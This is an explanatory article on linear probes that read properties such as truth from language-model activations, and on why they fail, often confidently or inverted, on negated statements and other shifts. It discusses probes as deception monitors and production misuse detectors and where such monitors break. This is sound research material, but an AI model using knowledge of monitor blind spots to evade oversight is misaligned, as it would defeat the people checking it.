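# Probes trained on one sentence construction that fail confidently on another

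## What is a probe, and what counts as a different sentence construction?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes between its input and its output. The property may be whether a statement is true, whether a sentence is grammatical, or which of two people in a sentence acted on the other. Researchers train a probe on examples whose answers they know and then apply it to new text. When all the training examples share one sentence construction, the probe can be wrong on another and still output high confidence. The best-known case is a truth probe that was trained on plain statements and fails on negated ones. Probes are one kind of reader, a trained system that takes activations and outputs a property of them. Activation oracles, another kind, are language models that answer questions about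 activations in words.

Researchers use probes partly for scientific reasons. The probability that a language model assigns to a sentence depends on both how grammatical the sentence is and how likely anyone is to write it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, therefore trained a probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and corrupted copies of them, to test whether the activations distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences independently of the sentence's probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence.

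The other use is monitoring. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes truth probes as candidate monitors for deception that need little computation and no change to the model. Google DeepMind already uses probes on Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts this at less than a ten-thousandth of what a second language model would need to check every prompt, with comparable accuracy.

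### From a sentence to activations

A language model first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a starting vector, the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention carries information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a small feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so after layer l the vector x at a token is

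xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + (what layer l adds).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. The activation at a given token and layer is the value of the sum at that point. In LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation consists of 4,096 numbers.

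Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so in "The city of Bhopal is in India.", the activation at "Bhopal" cannot depend on "India". As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only the last position has access to the whole input, which makes it a natural place to look for a property such as truth. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) read activations at the final token of each statement. For LLaMA3-8B they use layer 12, where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe instead averages its score over every token of a prompt, which matters below.

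### How a linear probe learns

Training starts with a set of labelled sentences. The researcher runs each one through the language model, stores the activation a at the chosen layer and token, and attaches a label y, say 1 for true and 0 for false. The language model's own weights stay as they are. All that training has to find is a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and a single extra number b, the bias. The probe multiplies each entry of a by its weight, adds up the products (written w·a), adds b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

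p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The raw score z = w·a + b is the logit. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. For a truth probe, p is the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

To choose w and b, the training procedure minimises a loss. Wang and colleagues use the standard one for N sentences:

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖².

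For a true statement, the first part is about 0.05 if the probe outputs 0.95 and about 3 if it outputs 0.05, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes on the training set. The second part penalizes large weights, and α sets how strongly.

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that an activation can therefore move any distance at right angles to w without changing the score. Information the model has computed about the sentence affects the score only if it moves the activation along w. The training sentences and the penalty on large weights determine the direction of w.

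### One fact in several constructions

A construction is a grammatical pattern for expressing content. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) writes the English active as [NP1 V NP2] and the passive as [NP2 be V-ed by NP1], where NP is a noun phrase and V is a verb. The construction stays the same when new words fill the same slots, but changes when the original words are put into another pattern.

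The data of Bürger and colleagues include the statement "The city of Bhopal is in India." They negate it by inserting one word: "The city of Bhopal is not in India." This changes the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated), and the correct label goes from true to false. A cleft splits a simple sentence in two to put one part in focus, which here rearranges the words: "It is India that the city of Bhopal is in." The cleft ends with "in" instead of "India" and looks less like the original than the negation does, but its label is still true.

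For questions about who did what to whom, the relevant property is each noun's role. In "The doctor treated the lawyer", the doctor is the agent, who acts, and the lawyer is what grammarians call the patient, who undergoes the action. The passive keeps both roles and reverses the order of the nouns. Huddleston and Pullum, in *Information packaging*, treat such pairs as having the same core meaning, since if one is true the other must be, and as differing only in how they present the information. Either person can be the agent, and each version can be active or passive, so two people and one verb give four sentences.

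| Sentence | Role of the doctor | Place of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | first |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | second |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | first |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | second |

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 test families of this kind, with pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student. The sentences include actives, passives, clefts, relative clauses ("the doctor who treated the nurse") and datives ("the teacher gave the student a book"). Each family crosses role with position, so a method that uses only word order gets half of the family wrong.

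### Distribution shift, and what a held-out score can show

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Formally, the pairs of activation and label (a, y) follow different joint distributions in training and in use. The difference need not be grammatical. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained their simplest linear probe on short prompts. With its threshold fixed, it missed about 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones.

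*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of the field, distinguishes generalisation to new grammatical structures from generalisation to new domains, such as another topic or style, and to new languages. Replacing the Bhopal sentence with "The city of Lyon is in France" changes only the vocabulary. "The giant anteater is a fish" changes the topic but is still a plain affirmative statement. Translating the Bhopal sentence into German changes the language, and inserting "not" changes the construction.

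In practice the kinds of shift overlap. A passive adds the words "was" and "by", and a translation often rearranges the sentence. The taxonomy cites work on multilingual BERT, an older language model. After learning a task from English examples, the model did well on languages in other scripts but had systematic trouble where word order differs, as between English and Japanese. A failure in a new language may therefore be partly a failure on a new construction. Comparisons within one language and one topic, with the same participants, give the clearest evidence about the effect of construction.

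Researchers usually test a probe by splitting their sentences at random, training on one part (70% in Jayabahu's case) and reporting the score on the rest. If all the sentences come from one template, a fixed frame of words with slots to fill, then the test sentences come from it too. Jayabahu notes that such random splits do not show that a probe generalises to independent templates. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple example of why. If every sentence has the form "The SUBJECT VERBED the OBJECT", the second word is always the subject, and each grammatical role always has the same position in the sentence.

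Suppose one probe identifies the agent by its grammatical role and another simply picks the first noun. On active sentences they give identical answers, so both score 100% on the training set and the held-out set. On passives that name both participants, the grammatical-role probe still scores 100%, but the first-noun probe scores 0%. The held-out score showed that neither probe had merely memorised individual sentences, but it could not distinguish between the two probes. That requires sentences on which they give different answers. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test of models that take both images and text, includes sentences in six languages that put the patient first for this purpose.

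### AUROC, accuracy and confidence on six statements

Suppose a truth probe produces the following outputs. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | In fact | Logit | Output p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India. | true | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| The city of Lyon is in France. | true | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| The city of Osaka is in Peru. | false | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| The city of Nairobi is in Kenya. | true | 2.2 | 0.90 |
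| The city of Quito is in Norway. | false | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| The city of Oslo is in Chile. | false | 0.4 | 0.60 |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well scores order the examples. Google's *Classification*, a course page on machine learning, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. The true statement scores higher in every pair except Nairobi against Osaka, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half. Perfect order gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and perfectly reversed order gives 0.

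Accuracy at a threshold is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly at a given cut-off. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies all six statements as true and gets three right, an accuracy of 0.50. At 0.85 it gets five right, an accuracy of 0.83, even though its outputs are the same. But knowing that 0.85 is the better cut-off requires labelled examples of the same construction, and for a new construction there may be none.

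Confidence is the probability that the probe assigns to its own verdict, which is p when the verdict is "true" and 1 − p when it is "false". At the 0.5 cut-off, the probe is 95% confident that Osaka is in Peru. Its average confidence over the six examples is 0.87, but its accuracy is only 0.50. A probe is well calibrated when its average confidence matches its accuracy, so this one is poorly calibrated here.

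If the six outputs stay the same but the labels are swapped, so that every true statement counts as false and every false one as true, the AUROC drops to 1/9, or 0.11. Accuracy at 0.5 is still 0.50, and average confidence is still 0.87. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can therefore be the same for a probe that sorts almost perfectly and for one that sorts almost perfectly backwards. An AUROC well below 0.5 is an inversion. Unlike a probe at chance, an inverted probe can be made better than chance without retraining by reversing its verdicts, Google notes. This changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. However, someone has to know that the reversal is needed, and they can't tell from the outputs alone.

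A confident error does more harm than an uncertain one because it is less likely to be checked. Kramár and colleagues combine their probe with a slower and more expensive language model in a cascade. The cascade accepts the probe's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to the language model, about 8% of cases in one configuration. Applied to the six statements with limits of 0.15 and 0.85, it would send Quito and Oslo to the language model but accept Osaka, at 0.95, as true. A person reading the scores would also be more likely to check a statement scored 0.60 than one scored 0.95.

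## What happens when a probe trained on plain statements meets negated ones?

A truth probe that works on statements in general should reverse its classification when a researcher adds "not" to a statement. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and the probes' results on negated statements range from almost always wrong to clearly better than chance. Much of the variation comes from the choice of language model and layer.

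### The first classifier and the first test

The classifier in the first negation test comes from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences, few of which contain a negation. The sentences cover six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, they filled sentence templates from tables, using an item's own entry for a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and an entry from another row for a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and the opposite of each, and two people checked the answers.

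Their classifier is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and ends in the same function σ. Its input is the last token's activation at one of five layers of OPT-6.7b or Llama-2-7B, two open models from Meta with 32 layers each.

Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, which is a stricter test than a random split. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b at its best layer and 83% for Llama-2-7B, where it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When they retrained the OPT-6.7b classifier on randomly shuffled labels, it reached only 62.5% accuracy on the sentences it was trained on, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not simply memorise the training sentences.

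Testing a probe on a held-out topic shows little about how it handles other constructions when nearly every sentence is affirmative. Azaria and Mitchell report scores for a few extra sentences, two of them negated. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08, which is correct because both sentences are false. But a classifier that gave a low score to every negated sentence would also have got them right.

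Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, added the missing negated sentences. They rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model with 60 layers, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. They also added a seventh set of affirmative sentences, this one about capitals. Then they negated statements from two of the topics, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements in each set are true.

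They trained the probes in two ways. The narrow training used only affirmative sentences and left out the topic being tested. The wider training used all seven affirmative sets, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, plus negated sentences from the other topic. For the test on negated scientific facts, those added sentences were 550 negated statements about companies. The accuracies were as follows:

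| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Scientific facts, negated, narrow training | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Scientific facts, negated, wider training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Companies, affirmative | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Companies, negated, narrow training | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Companies, negated, wider training | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

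After narrow training, five of the six accuracies on negated statements are below 0.5. A badly placed threshold cannot explain this, because a probe that labels every statement true still scores 0.5 when half of them are true. To score 0.37, it must label false statements true about 25 percentage points more often than it labels true statements true. But the reversal is far from complete. A probe that gave every negated sentence the same label as its affirmative original would have scored about 0.2.

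The results of the wider training are harder to dismiss, because those probes had trained on the same facts in affirmative form and on hundreds of negated sentences. Their accuracy still did not exceed 0.63.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that tracks truth in the training sets but not reliably elsewhere. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". To train a probe with labels, researchers need sentences whose truth value nobody disputes, and the true ones among these are almost always widely believed and easy to verify. A probe can therefore fit the labels about as well by tracking one of these other properties as by tracking truth. Adding negated sentences to the training set rules out the first candidate but leaves most of the others.

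A second experiment of theirs shows how easily a probe can pick up the negation itself. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe without labels on pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term of the loss shrinks as the sum of the two probabilities approaches 1, and the second shrinks as either probability approaches 0. The loss is zero for a perfect truth probe, but also for a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. At layer 56, Levinstein and Herrmann's probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones an average of 0.01, and its accuracy on truth was 57%. They had rescaled the activations of each group beforehand to hide the grammatical form, but the probe still separated the sentences by form.

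The numbers in both papers are out of date. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 30b are models from 2022 and early 2023, and probes on later models have done much better on negated statements.

### The same test on larger models

In Levinstein and Herrmann's narrow training, both the topic and the polarity differed between training and testing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, changed only the polarity. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The topics were animal classes, city locations, element symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries, and translations of Spanish words.

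They used eight Llama models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with a base version and a version tuned for chat or instructions at each size. They tried four kinds of probe on each model. The first two were the standard linear probe and a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The third was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between true and false statements. The fourth used the direction from the average false activation to the average true one. They read activations from one layer of each model, chosen by the same measure of separation that Bürger and colleagues used. This was layer 12 or 13 in the smaller models and layer 33 in the 70-billion-parameter models.

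| Model | Topics, out of six, with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice among the four probes made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than to the probing technique. They think these models lack a direction that separates true from false in both plain and negated statements, and that a simple probe finds such a direction wherever a model has one.

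The bar for success is lenient, though. An AUROC of 0.55 passes, even though the false negated statement scores above the true one in 45 of 100 pairs. A topic counts as zero whether the probe ranks its statements at chance or in perfectly reversed order. A probe can also pass while it classifies every negated statement the same way. Six out of six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct means better than chance on every topic, which is much less than a monitor would need.

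The models also differ in more than size. Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than Llama-2-13B but does equally well, so Bao and colleagues write about capability rather than parameter count. A comment under the online report *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares models within one generation. Its writer co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark train probes on statements together with their opposites. Across Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes seemed to generalise better in the larger models, and in the largest they often did well on negated sentences.

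The same comment rules out the possibility that the probe for that model had learned only how probable a sentence is. True negated sentences tend to be less probable than false ones, since people seldom write that Beijing is not in Canada. The correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the sentence was −0.63 for negated sentences about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish words. A probe that relied only on probability would therefore have tended to label true sentences as false and false ones as true.

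Llama-2-7B is the clearest failure in the table and the hardest to interpret. Bao and colleagues chose layers using affirmative, negated and compound statements together, and in this model they found a clear separation of true from false for only one topic. The activations may have held little information about truth, or affirmative and negated statements may separate in opposite directions, so that the differences cancel when the statements are pooled. Azaria and Mitchell got their 83% from layer 16 of the same model. Results from a single layer per model cannot show whether a direction that works for both polarities is absent or only appears in a later layer.

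### One model, layer by layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at every layer. Their main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and their simplest task consists of 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France." They trained each probe on 70% of these, tested it on the rest, and then applied it at the same layer to the negated versions. The probe subtracts the average training activation μ instead of learning a bias, so p = σ(w·(a − μ)).

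On held-out affirmative statements, the probes are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes of layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC close to 0. They rank almost every pair of true and false statements in the wrong order, so the false "The city of Paris is not in France" scores higher than the true "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In the middle layers, the inversion disappears and the probes do well on negated statements.

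The ordinary held-out score is about the same at layer 5, where the probe sorts negated statements backwards, as at layer 25, where it sorts them correctly. A researcher who chose a layer by that score alone could easily choose one where the probe gets negated statements backwards.

Poulis and colleagues trace the change with two directions that Bürger and colleagues had proposed to explain the failure on negation. True and false statements separate the same way along the first direction whether they are affirmative or negated, but negation reverses the separation along the second. At layer 7, the second direction accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the first for only about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounts for about 0.33. By layer 16, the first has the larger share and the second's share is shrinking. Bürger and colleagues had worked at layer 12,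 so Poulis and colleagues regard the pair of directions as a passing stage in the model's computation.

This partly reconciles the earlier results. Bao and colleagues read the 8-billion-parameter models at layers 12 and 13, just above the inverted range and in the middle of the changeover. If some topics change over at earlier layers than others, success on four topics out of six is roughly what one would expect there, and a deeper layer might have given a higher count. This remains a guess, because Poulis and colleagues tested negation only on cities. Some of the apparent difference between models may reflect how far the changeover had progressed at the layer Bao and colleagues read.

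Levinstein and Herrmann's result fits less well. Their probes read layers 52 to 60 of 60, well past the middle, and should have worked if LLaMA 30b behaved like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They may have failed because the model is older, which would agree with Bao and colleagues' explanation, or because statements about scientific facts and companies are more varied than one template about cities. The last layers may also be less suitable for probes. In Llama-2-7B, Azaria and Mitchell's average accuracy fell from 83% at layer 16 to 71% at the last layer. Testing probes on the negated facts at every layer of LLaMA 30b, and in a newer model, would help separate these explanations.

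The range from layer 4 to layer 10 applies to one model reading bare statements. Poulis and colleagues also tested a smaller Llama and two Gemma models from Google, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In all of them, probes carried over well among the simple factual tasks, including negation, though the choice of layer still mattered. When they put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers, on affirmative and negated sentences alike.

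### Did the probes find a representation of truth?

Nobody in this literature disputes that the failure occurs. Bao and colleagues, who reject Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation, reproduce it on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, and Poulis and colleagues find that it is most extreme in a newer model. They also agree that in some models and at some layers, a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranks negated ones well.

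Researchers disagree about what the failing probes had detected. Levinstein and Herrmann think it was probably something other than truth. Bao and colleagues think the probe accurately reflects a model whose own representation is inconsistent. A model may also get negated sentences wrong in its own answers, in which case a probe that misclassifies them could be reflecting the model accurately.

Bao and colleagues trained the same probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights to show that the probes do not create the truth direction themselves. The AUROC on held-out statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights. So whatever the probes detect comes from the model's training. The result does not show whether they detect truth or a correlate of truth, because training would produce both. Bao and colleagues say their probes are likely to capture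 an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

Probes in layers 4 to 10 seem to pick up more than the surface features that Poulis and colleagues suggest early-layer probes detect. To sort held-out statements about cities almost perfectly, a probe needs activations that already carry information about which city belongs to which country. This is knowledge about the world, even if the model has not yet combined it with the "not" to work out whether the whole sentence is true. On this reading, the early probes found something real and useful that happens to match truth only in affirmative sentences.

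Philosophers require more than a good score to call something a representation. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from Harding: the pattern must carry information about a property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour.

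The negation test bears on the information condition. If a probe fails, the direction it found does not track truth for both plain and negated statements, although another direction in the same activations may. Passing does not show that the model uses the direction, and Bao and colleagues did not test whether the model relies on the one their probes found. Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim that language models lack beliefs, and treat the question as empirical.

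Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster who takes stock tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing every tip, but the uncle neither believes those predictions nor buys shares based on them. Similarly, reversing an inverted probe's output on every sentence that contains "not" would make the probe accurate for cities at layer 5, but would not show that the model itself treats those sentences as true or false at that layer.

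Recent work on role-play supports their wider worry that other correlates remain once negation is dealt with. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, applied eight existing probes to 8,916 answers that three language models gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. The researchers call for training data in which truth does not correlate with the concepts that a probe could detect instead.

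## Why does the reading fail or turn upside down?

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements with a short equation. On their account, a probe trained on affirmative statements picks up two signals that both match truth in its training data. In negated statements, one signal still matches truth and the other is reversed. Whether the probe still classifies these statements correctly or gets them backwards depends on which signal is stronger.

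### Two directions for truth

The equation describes activations at the final token of a statement. Bürger and colleagues used six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, which makes twelve sets of statements. They approximate the activation a of a statement in set i as

a ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

The first term, μᵢ, is the average activation of the set. It reflects whatever the set's statements share, such as their topic, their template and, in a negated set, the word "not". The number τ (tau) is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for all twelve sets.

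Only τ multiplies t_G, the general truth direction, so a true statement lies further along t_G than a false one whether or not it contains a "not". The multiplier of t_P, the polarity-sensitive truth direction, is the product τp:

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Bhopal is in India. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Bhopal is in Peru. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Bhopal is not in India. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
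| The city of Bhopal is not in Peru. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the statement would be true without its "not", which here means whenever the sentence mentions India. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports a direction in Llama-2 that tracks this value. Statements about cities vary there along three perpendicular directions: the truth of the whole statement, the truth of the statement without its negation, and the presence of the negation. The equation of Bürger and colleagues has no separate term for the third direction, because each negated set has its own average.

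In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had already suggested a similar feature, "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. A probe that follows t_P therefore detects whether the city and the country belong together, although Poulis and colleagues describe t_P as mainly reflecting sentence polarity.

To estimate the two directions, Bürger and colleagues take equal numbers of statements from each set and use least squares. This means that they choose the t_G and t_P that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the real activations and the approximated ones. If half of each set is true, the solution comes down to averages. Let d_A be half the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative activation, with each set's own average subtracted first, and let d_N be the same for negated statements. Then

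t_G = (d_A + d_N)/2 and t_P = (d_A − d_N)/2.

t_G is the part of the true-false difference that the two polarities share, and t_P is the part that changes sign between them. With a single topic, the equation would fit these averages perfectly for any language model, because any two vectors can be written as the sum and difference of two others. A good fit is informative about the language model only because the same t_G and t_P have to work for all six topics.

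### What a probe learns from affirmative statements alone

In affirmative statements p is always 1, so the equation becomes a ≈ μᵢ + τ(t_G + t_P), and the two directions appear only as a sum. A probe whose weights are the average true activation minus the average false activation therefore learns w = t_G + t_P, up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the order of the scores.

To see how this probe scores a statement, subtract the set's average from the activation and multiply the result by w. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the projections are

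- affirmative: τ(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)
- negated: τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two vectors. The assumption of right angles matters only for the first line. On negated statements the cross terms cancel at any angle, because (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) is always |t_G|² − |t_P|². The sign of the reading depends only on which vector is longer.

The table below sets |t_G| to 1 and varies |t_P|. The values in its last two columns also depend on the assumption that individual activations follow a bell curve around the equation's value, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

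| Length of t_P | Projection of a true affirmative statement | Projection of a true negated statement | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | +3.25 | −1.25 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

When t_P is short, the probe still reads negated statements correctly, but with a smaller margin. The margin vanishes at equal lengths and reverses when t_P is longer. A longer t_P also raises the AUROC on affirmative statements, where it is a second useful signal about truth, so the probe that scores best on affirmative statements gets negated ones backwards.

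When a probe is in use, it has no average to subtract for the negated set, and it keeps the threshold it learned in training. If the word "not" shifts all activations in the same direction, all the negated scores move up or down together. This leaves the AUROC among negated statements unchanged, but it can push nearly all their scores to one side of the threshold.

Most truth probes use the logistic loss instead of a difference of averages, and this changes the direction they learn. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a second feature varies among the training statements and its direction overlaps with the truth direction. The logistic probe's direction tilts away from the second feature's, which reduces interference. They prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread among true and false statements, the probe's weights are the difference of averages multiplied by Σ⁻¹, where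 Σ is the matrix that records how widely activations scatter in each direction. The cross terms cancel here too. The reading stays correct if t_G is longer than t_P relative to the scatter along each, so a logistic probe can stay correct where a difference of averages inverts, or the reverse.

The two methods can give quite different directions. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark trained both on affirmative statements about cities, then added each direction to the model's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model treats false statements as true, as confidently as it does true ones). The difference of averages scored 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So the formula t_G + t_P is exact for one kind of probe and a first approximation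 for the other.

### Evidence for the two directions

The main test of the equation used layer 12 of the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B. Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P from five topics and measured how well each direction separates true from false statements on the sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC is close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, and 0.98 when they pool all the topics. Along t_P, it is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. An AUROC near 0 on a held-out topic is hard to explain as noise, which would give a value near 0.5.

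They also tested how many directions capture the differences between true and false statements across the sets. For each set, they took the average true and average false activations, subtracted the set's mean, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Of a possible twelve directions, the first two accounted for more than 60% of the variance in these averages. These two nearly coincide with t_G and t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions). Statements joined by "and" or "or", and German translations, did not add a third direction of comparable size. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

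At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the direction learned from affirmative statements barely separates true negated statements from false ones, as in the middle row of the table. This fits the finding of Poulis and colleagues that t_G and t_P have equal shares of the truth-related variance at that layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the shares they report make t_P roughly twice as long as t_G, because variance grows with the square of length. The equation then predicts an inversion, which they found.

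Marks and Tegmark found the same three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negations separate along the opposite direction. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and after that they line up.

An experiment on a much smaller model gave a result close to the bottom row. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in all four forms and found a cosine similarity of −0.415 between d_A and d_N in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine equals (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)/(|t_G|² + |t_P|²), which makes t_P about 1.56 times as long as t_G. The direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative facts and 0.08 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.95 on the negated ones. So the activations of the negated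 statements did contain a usable truth signal, but the affirmative probe usually scored false negated statements above true ones.

Vicidomini then took pairs of true and false statements from both polarities and computed the main direction of the differences within pairs, without using information about which statements were negated. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with t_P and 0.16 with t_G, as expected if t_P is the longer vector. The result comes from a single small model studied by one independent researcher, but it agrees with the equation in sign and approximate size.

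The equation also narrows the disagreement over what failing probes detect, which has Levinstein and Herrmann on one side and Bao and colleagues on the other. If the equation is right, a probe trained on affirmative statements learns both a general truth direction and a feature that matches truth only in the training data, in proportions that depend on the model and the layer.

### Two features that agree in training

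Nothing in the derivation is special to truth. Marks and Tegmark put the general case in terms of one feature that correlates with truth in two datasets and another that correlates with it positively in the first and negatively in the second. Call the features f and g, each with a value of +1 or −1, and suppose they contribute to the activation along directions u and v:

a ≈ μ + f u + g v.

The researcher wants to read f. In the training data g always equals f, so the probe learns u + v. Suppose that in the new data the correlation between g and f is c, and that u and v are at right angles. Then the average projection of a case with label f is

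f(|u|² + c|v|²).

In training, c is 1. If f and g are unrelated in the new data, c is 0 and the second term averages to zero. The probe makes more mistakes because g now adds noise to its score, but it still tends to order the cases correctly. When c is −1, g pushes the score toward the wrong answer in every case, and the reading inverts if v is longer than u.

This may explain why negation does so much more damage than a change of topic. New vocabulary usually weakens the link between truth and some other feature, while inserting "not" reverses the link between truth and close association in every sentence. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that a feature's link to truth has systematically reversed, rather than just that the input is unfamiliar.

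Comparisons of numbers may be another case. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", while in LLaMA-2-70B they separate along the same direction. A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would produce the pattern in the smaller model, since it is present when a "larger than" statement is true and when a "smaller than" statement is false. Marks and Tegmark did not test for this feature.

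### The first-noun shortcut

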